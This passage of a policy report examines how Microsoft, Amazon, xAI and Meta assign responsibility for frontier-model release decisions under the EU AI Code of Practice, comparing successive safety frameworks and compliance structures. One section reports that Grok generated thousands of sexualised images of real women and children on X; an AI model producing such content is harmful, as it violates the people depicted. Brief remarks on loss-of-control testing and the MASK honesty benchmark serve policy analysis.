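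The revision added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the capabilities that Microsoft tracks. Microsoft must now screen any model that falls under the frontier rules of the AI Act or the two state laws, and any model that it has substantially fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is substantial if it used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. If Microsoft does not know the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 operations as the threshold.

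That definition is unusually good evidence of EU influence because the Commission's July 2025 guidelines use the same one-third test and California's SB 53 does not. The guidelines use it to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The EU therefore seems to have affected which models Microsoft tests.

Microsoft's revision of its framework did not change who decides whether to release a model. In both the first version and the current one, staff document the model's capabilities and recommend whether to release it. They have to argue that protections have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. Under both versions, "The Executive Officers (or their delegates) will make the final decision." Microsoft also promises in both to pause development and deployment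 if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Microsoft may already have been doing what it added, which would support the selection reading. But the new framework sets no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation, and it describes Microsoft as still researching how to test for them. In those two areas, the Code has changed the list of risks but has not yet produced a test that could delay a release.

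The framework does not name the Executive Officers. Microsoft describes a Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, that holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them.

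Both versions also provide for independent internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft's published arrangements are therefore closer to the Code's assurance role than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but they were in place five months before the Commission published the Code.

### Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from February 2025 and carries out the commitments of May 2024, as Microsoft's does. It applies to models that Amazon develops, such as its Nova series, and covers three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; and the automation of AI research. It sets no threshold for loss of control or harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that the Code names.

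Amazon describes more exactly than Google what happens after a worrying test result. If a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team must tell the senior vice-president for the team developing the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership reviews the planned protections and approves them before release. It also considers a report on how well the protections work when making a "go/no-go decision".

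The governance section of Amazon's framework does not specify which senior leaders decide, or what happens if they disagree. It gives no role to the board or internal audit. Amazon may apply its ordinary corporate controls to the framework without mentioning them in that section.

Amazon promised to revisit the document at least once a year, but no revised version seems to be public. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, submitted to an international reporting scheme on 31 October 2025, still referred readers to the same document three months after the company signed the Code. The AI Office may have a newer or fuller version, but the public record shows no change in Amazon's rules for releasing a model as a result of signing.

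| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 17 May 2024 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Latest public version | 17 April 2026 | February 2026 | February 2025 |
| Names the Code | No | Yes | No |
| Makes the release decision | "The appropriate governance function" | Executive Officers or their delegates | Senior leadership |
| Audit of the company's procedures | Not mentioned | Independent internal audit | Not mentioned |
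| Harmful manipulation | Exploratory threshold | Tracked without thresholds | Not covered |

### What earlier EU laws had required

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, has required companies that monitor people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss them for doing their job. Companies must also assess risky uses of personal data before starting them.

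The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, covers Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Under Article 28, each must have a compliance function that is independent of its business operations. The senior manager who heads it reports directly to the management body and cannot be removed without that body's approval. The Digital Services Act, which addresses illegal content and other dangers of online platforms, requires a similar function for very large services such as YouTube, LinkedIn and Amazon's store. The companies must also assess these services' systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit.

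On paper, the Digital Markets Act protects a compliance officer better than the Code protects the executive who monitors AI risk, because the Code does not specify whom that executive reports to or how they can be removed. Because the Act applies to them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon already knew how to create an independent post to satisfy the Commission. None of the three companies' AI frameworks gives the head of compliance under the Act a role in decisions about models.

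Google and Microsoft also had European subsidiaries, mainly in Ireland, and Amazon had them mainly in Luxembourg. Unlike OpenAI's framework, Google's and Microsoft's do not name a responsible European entity. The European Commission lists the three signatories only as "Amazon", "Google" and "Microsoft".

### Legal compliance and the safety function

Staff in a compliance department work out what the law requires, turn it into instructions and keep evidence that colleagues followed them. At Microsoft, for example, each online service has a governance, risk and compliance team. Microsoft says these teams maintain a common set of controls and update them when laws change or auditors find a problem. Microsoft similarly added the AI Act's list of banned uses to an internal Restricted Use Policy, which employees must consult before they develop or deploy an AI system.

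Staff in a safety function study the model to find out what it can do and how someone might misuse it, and they may discover a danger that no law mentions. They need scientific skill and access to the model more than knowledge of EU law.

The Code requires both administrative and technical work. A compliance officer can make sure that a Model Report reaches the AI Office on time, but is unlikely to know whether a biology test was hard enough for its result to be reassuring.

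### Who took on the Code's duties

Of the three companies, Microsoft has published the most about its compliance capacity. It was among the first providers to publish a model card and a training data summary for a model, its image generator MAI-Image-1, under the Code's transparency chapter. A team of policy, legal and engineering staff periodically reviews such documents. Microsoft also examined more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for developing and using AI. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed to the new version.

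Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group of specialists who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. Under the framework, experts independent of the team developing a model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. The documents do not link the increase in operations to the Code, and it could equally reflect the number of AI products Microsoft now sells.

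Amazon divides the work in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested the company's most capable model for all three dangers in Amazon's framework and judged it safe to release. All seven authors worked in Amazon's Nova Responsible AI group. In Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Building trust into AI*, an applied scientist at Amazon describes preparing models, from the earliest stage of training, to adapt to rules set by a separate policy team. Both arrangements may have existed before July 2025, and neither source connects them with the Code.

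The evidence on Google mostly shows who speaks for the company. Its head of global affairs announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code. Massin (2026), its head of government affairs for the EU institutions, announced in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that it was signing the EU's second code, on labelling AI-generated content. Version 3.0 of the safety framework, by contrast, appeared in the responsibility and safety section of Google DeepMind's website with three named authors. Policy executives usually announce regulatory decisions, so these announcements reveal little about who writes Google's Model Reports.

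At Microsoft and Amazon, lawyers and policy staff interpret rules and manage some of the documents, while technical staff evaluate models. Neither company has published a list of who holds each of the Code's four responsibilities, and Google gives even less detail. A job advertisement for a safety researcher responsible for Model Reports, or a new post reporting to the board on systemic risk, would be better evidence that the Code had affected the work of safety teams.

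### Whether compliance departments help safety researchers

A compliance department can give researchers a route to executives. Suppose a tester finds, days before a model's release, that it could help someone attack a water system. The tester may struggle to persuade a product manager to postpone the launch. A lawyer who warns that the release could break the AI Act has a stronger position, because a company with $400 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $12 billion. Under Amazon's framework, such results go to legal counsel as well as to the head of the model team.

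Established departments also have reporting channels that a young AI company would have to create. Microsoft lets employees raise concerns about its framework anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It recently updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to cover concerns about AI. Compliance staff can handle deadlines and paperwork, which leaves researchers more time for testing.

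However, lawyers may narrow the safety question. When a researcher doubts that a test was good enough to reveal a danger, a lawyer may ask only whether the model crossed the threshold written in the framework. If it didn't, the release can comply with the company's rules even though the advice to executives leaves out the researcher's doubt. Lawyers may also discourage staff from recording their worries, because a regulator could later ask for the records. Google's concern about exposing trade secrets shows that a signatory can regard disclosure as a risk.

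Scale could also make safety review routine. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Employees answer a few factual questions, and a system sends them the relevant requirements. This may free experts to concentrate on the most dangerous models. But a frontier model then enters a process designed mainly for ordinary software, and its treatment depends on staff classifying it correctly.

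Microsoft's revised framework is a small example of how a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary practice. In the first version, the company promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", although the Code's yearly minimum allows companies to do more. The loss is modest, since Microsoft still screens the models covered by the framework at least every six months.

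Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether researchers can present their own findings to the people who decide. Amazon's rule guarantees this only when a model exceeds a threshold. A result just below the threshold, or a dispute about whether the test was adequate, would go through the ordinary launch review. The framework does not require anyone to tell the lawyers or the Chief Security Officer.

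## xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the Grok models and builds them into X, the social network that used to be Twitter. It signed the safety and security chapter of the Code, which has the greatest effect on a company's organisation, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI has since renamed itself SpaceXAI.

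### Signing one chapter of three

xAI announced its decision in a post on X on 31 July 2025, the day before the Commission published its first list of signatories. Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*, quotes the statement. xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety chapter. It called other requirements of the AI Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright provisions as a clear overreach. It did not identify the harmful requirements or mention any new post or procedure.

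xAI must still meet its transparency and copyright obligations, although it did not sign the chapters that cover them. The European Commission notes beside its list of signatories that xAI must show compliance "via alternative adequate means".

A company trying to avoid work would have had little reason to sign only the safety chapter. That chapter requires months of testing and a report for each major model, while the transparency chapter mostly requires a signatory to fill in a form that the Code supplies. But the safety chapter, though longer, may constrain a company less than the copyright chapter does, because it lets a signatory write its own criteria for acceptable risk and allocate responsibilities "as suitable". The copyright chapter has specific rules for web crawlers, which could reduce the data available for training.

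Copyright lawsuits may also have influenced xAI's choice. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement for its 2026 share sale, discloses a suit alleging that the company used copyrighted works to train its AI models. If xAI had signed the copyright chapter, rightsholders could cite that commitment as a standard it had failed to meet. But the filing came ten months after xAI chose its chapter and does not show that the company faced such a suit in July 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the copyright chapter while authors were suing them over training data, so the threat of litigation cannot fully explain xAI's decision.

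xAI has been reluctant to reveal what it trains on. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI attached its response to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and listed sources such as "publicly available Internet data" and data from users and contractors without naming a single dataset. At the end of December 2025 it also sued California over the law, arguing that the required disclosures would expose trade secrets. This fits its objection to the transparency chapter. But the public summary of training content is a separate legal duty, which xAI could not avoid by declining that chapter.

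Public image best explains why xAI accepted the safety chapter. Two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless". The week before that report, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler. By signing only the safety chapter, xAI could answer its critics on safety and still oppose European regulation of its data. If that was the motive, the signature shows little about whether xAI had the staff and procedures to keep its commitments.

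### Training-data disclosure without the Code

SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives some idea of how the company complies by other means. The company updated it on 12 August 2026, the day it released Grok 4.6, a further-trained version of Grok 4.5, on the EU market. In the Commission's template, SpaceXAI ticked "No" for having signed a code with commitments to respect rightsholders' reservations, and described its own measures. It says it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out, respects instructions not to use a website's content for training, and considers a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude.

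The rest of the summary is vague. SpaceXAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and more than a billion images. In the template's section on large public datasets, it refers only to material from the internet. In the section on the most relevant domain names, it names X and describes the others by type, such as educational repositories and government sites. A newspaper could not tell from these answers whether SpaceXAI had trained on its articles.

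Full signatories must complete the same template, so xAI's decision not to sign the other two chapters does not explain the vagueness. The document shows that someone at the company can produce a required form on time, but it is much weaker evidence that the company can, or will, provide the information the form is meant to contain.

### Four versions of the safety framework

xAI had started writing a safety framework before the Code. Its draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from 20 February, applied only to future models. xAI planned to appoint a "risk owner" for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control. It also proposed provisional limits on test scores. For example, Grok might score no more than 20% on a test of finding mistakes in biology lab procedures, on which the average expert scored 38.4%. Safeguards would count as adequate only if the results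 were within the limits. xAI planned an updated version within three months but took six.

The finished framework (2025) is dated 20 August, three weeks after the signing announcement, and does not mention the Code. xAI now had two numerical conditions for release:

- Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry; and
- it had to lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure.

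In other respects, the August framework was weaker than the draft. xAI removed the rule that safeguards were adequate only within the limits, and wrote that it would "balance various factors" when deciding on releases. It no longer specified which areas would have risk owners. In February it had said it would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it said only that it "may" do so if it judged this warranted.

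The honesty condition was also a poor test for loss of control. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. A model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. Even a much lower rate of lying would be weak evidence that it wouldn't try to escape human control.

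xAI rewrote the document on 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It said the new version complied with SB 53 and adopted that law's definition of catastrophic risk. It kept both numerical conditions and made risk owners responsible for "periodic audits" of whether staff were following the framework. Again it did not mention the Code.

The Code first appears in the 30 June 2026 version of xAI's framework, eleven months after xAI announced it would sign and about a month before the Commission could impose fines. xAI cites the safety chapter as the source of its four main risk categories, including harmful manipulation, which earlier versions did not treat as a separate risk. It also commits to developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. This commitment closely follows Measure 4.2 and replaces a looser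 balancing of benefits and risks. The EU influenced these changes, but their timing suggests that approaching enforcement mattered more than the signature.

The June framework omits both of the earlier numerical conditions. xAI refers to "risk tiers" for each category but does not publish them, even though the Code calls for measurable tiers. The tiers may be in the version the AI Office receives. The Future of Life Institute included xAI among five developers whose fuller frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

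### Risk owners and the Code's four responsibilities

| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | No body named | No body named | No body named | No body named |
| Ownership | One planned risk owner for each of three areas | Unnamed risk owners | Unnamed risk owners | Unnamed risk owners |
| Support and monitoring | Nobody named | Nobody named | Risk owners monitor for incidents | Risk owners monitor for incidents |
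| Assurance | Compliance reviews, nobody named | Compliance reviews, nobody named | Risk owners carry out audits | Legal and compliance reviews, nobody named |
| Who approves a release | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Numerical conditions for release | Provisional examples | Two | Two | None published |

The term "risk owner" resembles the Code's ownership role, but xAI was using it five months before the Commission published the Code. xAI has never publicly named a risk owner or said how senior the post is. The December arrangement also conflicted with the Code's separation of roles. A risk owner who decided that Grok's filters against weapons questions were good enough could later have audited whether the company had followed its rules on those filters.

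In June, xAI dropped the audits and mentioned risk owners only in the section on incidents. The governance section is one short paragraph, in which xAI says it maintains structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws" but identifies no board, committee or executive. xAI has therefore adopted the Code's rule for deciding whether to release a model, but has not said publicly who applies it. The June text also omits an earlier assurance that employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

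The company's informal structure may be part of the reason. SpaceXAI's job advertisement *Paralegal* (2026) describes a "flat organizational structure" in which all employees are expected to be hands-on. A worried tester might reach the chief executive more quickly there than at Google. But the Code's detailed arrangement depends on an executive who monitors risk without running research or products, and a company with few layers of management may not have such an executive.

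### Safety staff and published tests

On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it actively hires safety researchers, but it gives no numbers and does not name the person in charge. xAI seems never to have published the size of its safety team, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team grew after the company signed.

Most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, according to a SOC Investment Group letter reported in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". These departures don't show that safety researchers in particular left. If any of the co-founders who left were risk owners, though, xAI had to reassign their duties while it was preparing for enforcement. It has not said publicly whether it did so.

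Another group wrote to investors in May 2026, asking for a public safety and governance plan if xAI continued to develop frontier models. Hedley, a former OpenAI employee involved in the letter, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board". This is a critic's judgement, but it is hard to rebut because xAI has not named the people responsible. The June framework partly met the group's request. It explains how xAI assesses risk, but not who governs the process.

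xAI's public documentation did improve after July 2025. According to ailabwatch, it published its first model card, a summary of a model's abilities and test results, at about the same time as the August framework. For Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* covers refusals to help with weapons and self-harm, honesty, and excessive flattery. Those tests take up about three pages near the end. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, a less reliable source, says the model launched without a card. The company may have added it shortly afterwards, since SpaceXAI writes there that it will bring the model to its consumer apps "at a later date".

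The AI Office should learn more from the Model Reports that the Code requires, especially about testing time. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 came out only a month after the previous flagship. That is little longer than the 20 business days of testing in the Code's example. SpaceXAI could have tested early versions during training, or argued that Grok 4.6 was similarly safe to Grok 4.5. Releasing models this quickly would still be demanding for a small safety team, and the AI Office could reasonably ask how long the testers had.

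### The Grok images and EU platform law

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make sexualised images of women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

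On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Probed by EU Over Grok's Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. The case concerns X's duties as a large platform under the Digital Services Act. xAI's duties under the Code and the AI Act concern its models, and the AI Office supervises them separately, so a fine for X would not mean that xAI had broken the Code. In December 2026, the week a separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect, Vergnolle still regarded the investigation as a test of whether the EU could enforce its platform law.

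Other authorities and individuals also acted:

- The influencer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January, and California's attorney general demanded that it stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to Law360 (2026).
- Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported.
- Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, brought a High Court claim over whether an AI developer is liable for images its users generate, described by Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers for what Grok makes*.

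None of these cases is based on the Code, and sexual images are not among the four systemic risks it names. But the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so xAI could not ignore the affair. It is unclear whether the system that made the images counts as a model with systemic risk.

The affair is still relevant to xAI's compliance capacity. In both August and December 2025, xAI wrote that it monitored public conversations with Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks. It meant risks such as help with weapons, but thousands of abusive images appeared on the same platform around the time it published the December version. Either its staff did not see the problem quickly or they lacked the authority to shut the feature down. A company needs both quick detection and that authority to meet the Code's incident-reporting deadlines.

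Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (22 January 2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and content moderation failures. These are mostly faults in the product rather than in tests for catastrophic risk. A company could take more care over catastrophic risk than over its product, but xAI's published frameworks offer little evidence that it does.

### Responsibility after the SpaceX merger

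The merger does not seem to have ended xAI's signature. SpaceXAI's training-data summary names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC". This appears to be the same legal entity under a new name, so its commitments should continue. The Commission still lists the signatory as xAI and does not list SpaceX, the new parent company, which therefore has not joined the Code itself.

SpacexAI LLC has an authorised representative, EDSR, in Tallinn, Estonia. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative to keep their documentation available and deal with the AI Office. The representative can forward requests to California but does not decide whether Grok is safe. OpenAI, by contrast, made its Irish subsidiary the provider in the EU and gave the subsidiary's board a duty to oversee systemic risk.

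It is less clear who oversees those decisions inside SpaceX. xAI published the June 2026 framework more than four months after the acquisition but does not mention SpaceX or its board in it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had acquired. The training-data summary names only SpacexAI LLC as the provider, so responsibility under the AI Act appears to rest with that company even where Cursor's staff contributed.

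SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 created new reasons to take compliance seriously. In its first filing, SpaceX told investors that the AI Act and the Californian and New York laws posed regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). By August it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). The disputes SpaceX described included cases over Grok's sexual images, privacy and intellectual property.

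Shareholders have little power to demand a stronger safety function. Under the bylaws described in SpaceX's filing, investors can put a proposal to a vote only if they hold at least 3% of the voting shares for six months and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Few outside investors in a company of SpaceX's size could meet those conditions.

A regulator may have more influence. Satter and colleagues reported a warning in the filing that inquiries into Grok's images could cost SpaceX access to some markets, though it was unclear whether this meant the whole group or only xAI. If a failure by xAI could threaten European sales of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, SpaceX's directors would have a much stronger reason to ask who approves Grok's releases.

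## Meta and others that did not sign

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. It has the same legal duties in the EU as OpenAI and Google, and in 2026 it made two senior positions responsible for judging whether its models are safe to release. Its case therefore helps test how much a signature reveals about a company's capacity to comply.

### Joel Kaplan's two arguments

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the Code, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). His two reasons, quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), were that the Code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and that some of its measures "go far beyond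 the scope of the AI Act". He did not specify the uncertainties or the measures. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* highlighted the Code's limits on collecting copyrighted content, but Kaplan did not single out copyright.

Kaplan had a point about uncertainty. The Code is meant to give signatories legal certainty, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta claims EU code could stifle AI Innovation* (2025), but that certainty is limited. Signatories get no legal presumption that they comply with the Act, and much of the Code depends on words such as "suitable" and "appropriate". A signatory could also carry out every measure in the copyright chapter and still lose a copyright case because, as A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* notes, following the chapter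 does not amount to complying with EU copyright law, which the courts interpret.

Refusing to sign removes none of this uncertainty. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but gives less detail than the Code about what it should contain, and Article 55 is equally brief about managing systemic risk. Meta faces the same open questions without an agreed set of answers. Kaplan's argument is stronger if signing itself adds a legal risk, for example because a rightsholder could use a broken commitment against the company in court. Meta's lawyers may have had this in mind, but Kaplan did not make that argument.

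His claim that the Code includes measures that go beyond the Act was better supported. Article 55 contains none of the Code's detail on committees, executives and risk culture. The copyright chapter also adds specific rules on crawling, including that signatories may copy only lawfully accessible content.

However, the Act anticipated much of this detail. Under Article 56, codes of practice should cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including procedures for managing systemic risk. The extra measures also bind only companies that choose to sign, but a company that rejected the Code as overreach still has to explain itself by reference to the Code if it carries out the gap analysis that the European Commission suggests.

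In July 2025, Meta could also have objected that it had no way to recall its open models. The Code may require a company to restrict or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable, but anyone could download Meta's best-known models, the Llama series, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed. The objection no longer applied to Meta's leading model, but Meta still did not sign.

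### How Meta complies without the Code

Meta still has duties under Articles 53 and 55 despite refusing to sign the Code, as Kroet noted in August 2025. The Llama models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, under the transition period described in Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The Muse models came later, so they don't get this extra time.

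Most of the public evidence concerns one duty in Article 53, the summary of training content. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark lists Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider. Meta answered "No" to the question of whether it had signed a code with commitments to respect rightsholders' reservations, so it had to describe its own measures. It wrote that its policy is to provide information about its web crawlers on a linked page for developers, and it referred readers to the same page for the most relevant domain names it had crawled. Meta can update that page at any time, so a publisher reading it now cannot be sure what it contained when Meta collected the data.

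The summary is also unclear about which model it covers. Meta gives 8 April 2026 as the date it placed Muse Spark on the EU market, but reports collecting training data up to June. The summary, updated on 8 July, must therefore also cover a later version that it does not name.

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin gave Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness in AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026), partly because readers must follow outside links for key facts. Signatories did little better. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives most of Anthropic's summaries the same two grades and rates OpenAI's only slightly more transparent. The researchers also list 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which they could find none. Google developed 14, Anthropic six and OpenAI four. None is Meta's, although Meta has released fewer models. Maynard's blog post *EU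 AI Act Training Transparency* reports that, as of mid-2026, Meta had used the official template, while Anthropic and Mistral, both full signatories, had not.

Meta, which refused to sign, has performed this duty about as well as the companies that signed. But the summary is a modest test because it mainly requires someone to fill in a form.

Much less is public about Article 55. Meta publishes safety reports on its main models, but it does not appear to have published the comparison with the Code that the Commission suggests, though it may have given one to the AI Office privately. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies that received the first information requests in August 2026, so outsiders do not know whether Meta was one of them.

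### Meta's releases in the EU

Meta's position on the Code did not change in 2026. It did sign the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content, so it objects to the General-Purpose AI Code rather than to voluntary codes in general.

A company can also reduce its duties by keeping its models out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU but continue to release text-only ones there, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*. Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the assistant's EU launch in March 2025, which began with only a chat function in six languages.

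Meta has still released its main models in the EU since refusing to sign the Code. Meta says it placed Muse Spark on the EU market on the day the model launched. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, its image generator, gives 7 July 2026 as the date of EU market placement. Its Muse agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a trip, arrived later in Europe than in America. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch on 7 December, three months after the American launch on 8 September, as StartupCafe's *Meta (Facebook) lansează Muse AI în Uniunea Europeană* (2026) reported.

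The Code probably didn't cause that delay, since the underlying models were already available in Europe. An agent that acts on people's behalf also raises privacy and competition questions, which other EU laws cover.

### Who approves a release at Meta

Meta published its first safety framework on 3 February 2025 to carry out commitments it had made in May 2024 (Meta, 2025). Under the framework, staff assessed the risk remaining after safeguards, and "a leadership team" then approved the release, required more safeguards or asked for further tests. Meta did not identify the team's members.

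The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from 7 April 2026 and is much more specific. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decide how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, which determines the protections it needs. The section on decisions then allows either of them to approve the model for release, but the section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the two people disagreed, the Chief AI Officer would presumably prevail as the director's supervisor.

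| Role in the Code | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Nobody named | The board oversees product and regulatory compliance in general |
| Ownership | Unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer |
| Support and monitoring | Reviewers from several disciplines, "as needed" | Director of Alignment and Risk; internal governance function |
| Assurance | Nobody named | Internal governance function periodically reviews risk management |
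| Release approval | Unnamed leadership team | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta describes this as a "Lines of Defense" model, the same idea behind Measure 8.1, and would probably satisfy that measure's loosely worded compulsory part. The Chief AI Officer must also make sure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power, which closely resembles Measure 8.2.

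Meta's structure would not satisfy the detailed arrangement, because the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse Spark. He therefore judges his own lab's work, and the person who runs the risk assessments reports to him. The internal governance function might provide a more independent view, but Meta does not say who leads it or whether it can delay a launch.

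The reporting channel has a similar weakness. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, and promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports will ultimately go to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so Wang would receive any complaint that he had approved a dangerous model.

### What else changed in the framework

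Meta widened its "critical" category of dangerous models, which used to cover only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, to include models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks, alongside hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It did not add harmful manipulation, which the Code also names.

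It also relaxed the label for each category, from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. The practical change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the first version also let work resume once safeguards had reduced the risk enough. But the first version limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team, while the new one specifies only "heightened access controls".

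Meta used the high-risk category soon afterwards. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, dated 9 July 2026, found that the model reached the high-risk threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. Outsiders can read this reasoning because Meta now promises to publish a report for each frontier release, including an account of the internal process behind the recommendation to release.

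The dates suggest that Meta wrote some of these rules in a hurry. The new framework is dated one day before the launch of Muse Spark, the first model released under it, so staff must have tested the model against a draft or the old version. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" on launch day. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch. Under the Code, a signatory can deliver its full Model Report that late only with the AI Office's acceptance and an interim report.

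### What Meta's case implies about signatures

Meta refused to sign the code, but its published rules identify who approves a release more clearly than those of Google, which signed the full code, or xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Whether a company signed is therefore poor evidence of whether it has decided who is responsible.

The Code may still have influenced Meta. Meta does not mention the Code in its framework, but it promises to update the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or Meta's adherence to it has been "materially undermined". The Code uses the same test for Framework assessments. Google's framework also includes this test, but Meta adopted the wording without signing, so Google's use of it cannot be credited to Google's signature.

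Other parts of Meta's framework seem to come from elsewhere. Its threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, the same as in California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. If Meta trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the AI Act would presume that it posed systemic risk, but Meta's framework would cover it only if its dangerous capabilities were likely to be unusually advanced. Otherwise, Meta would need another procedure to meet Article 55, and it has not published one.

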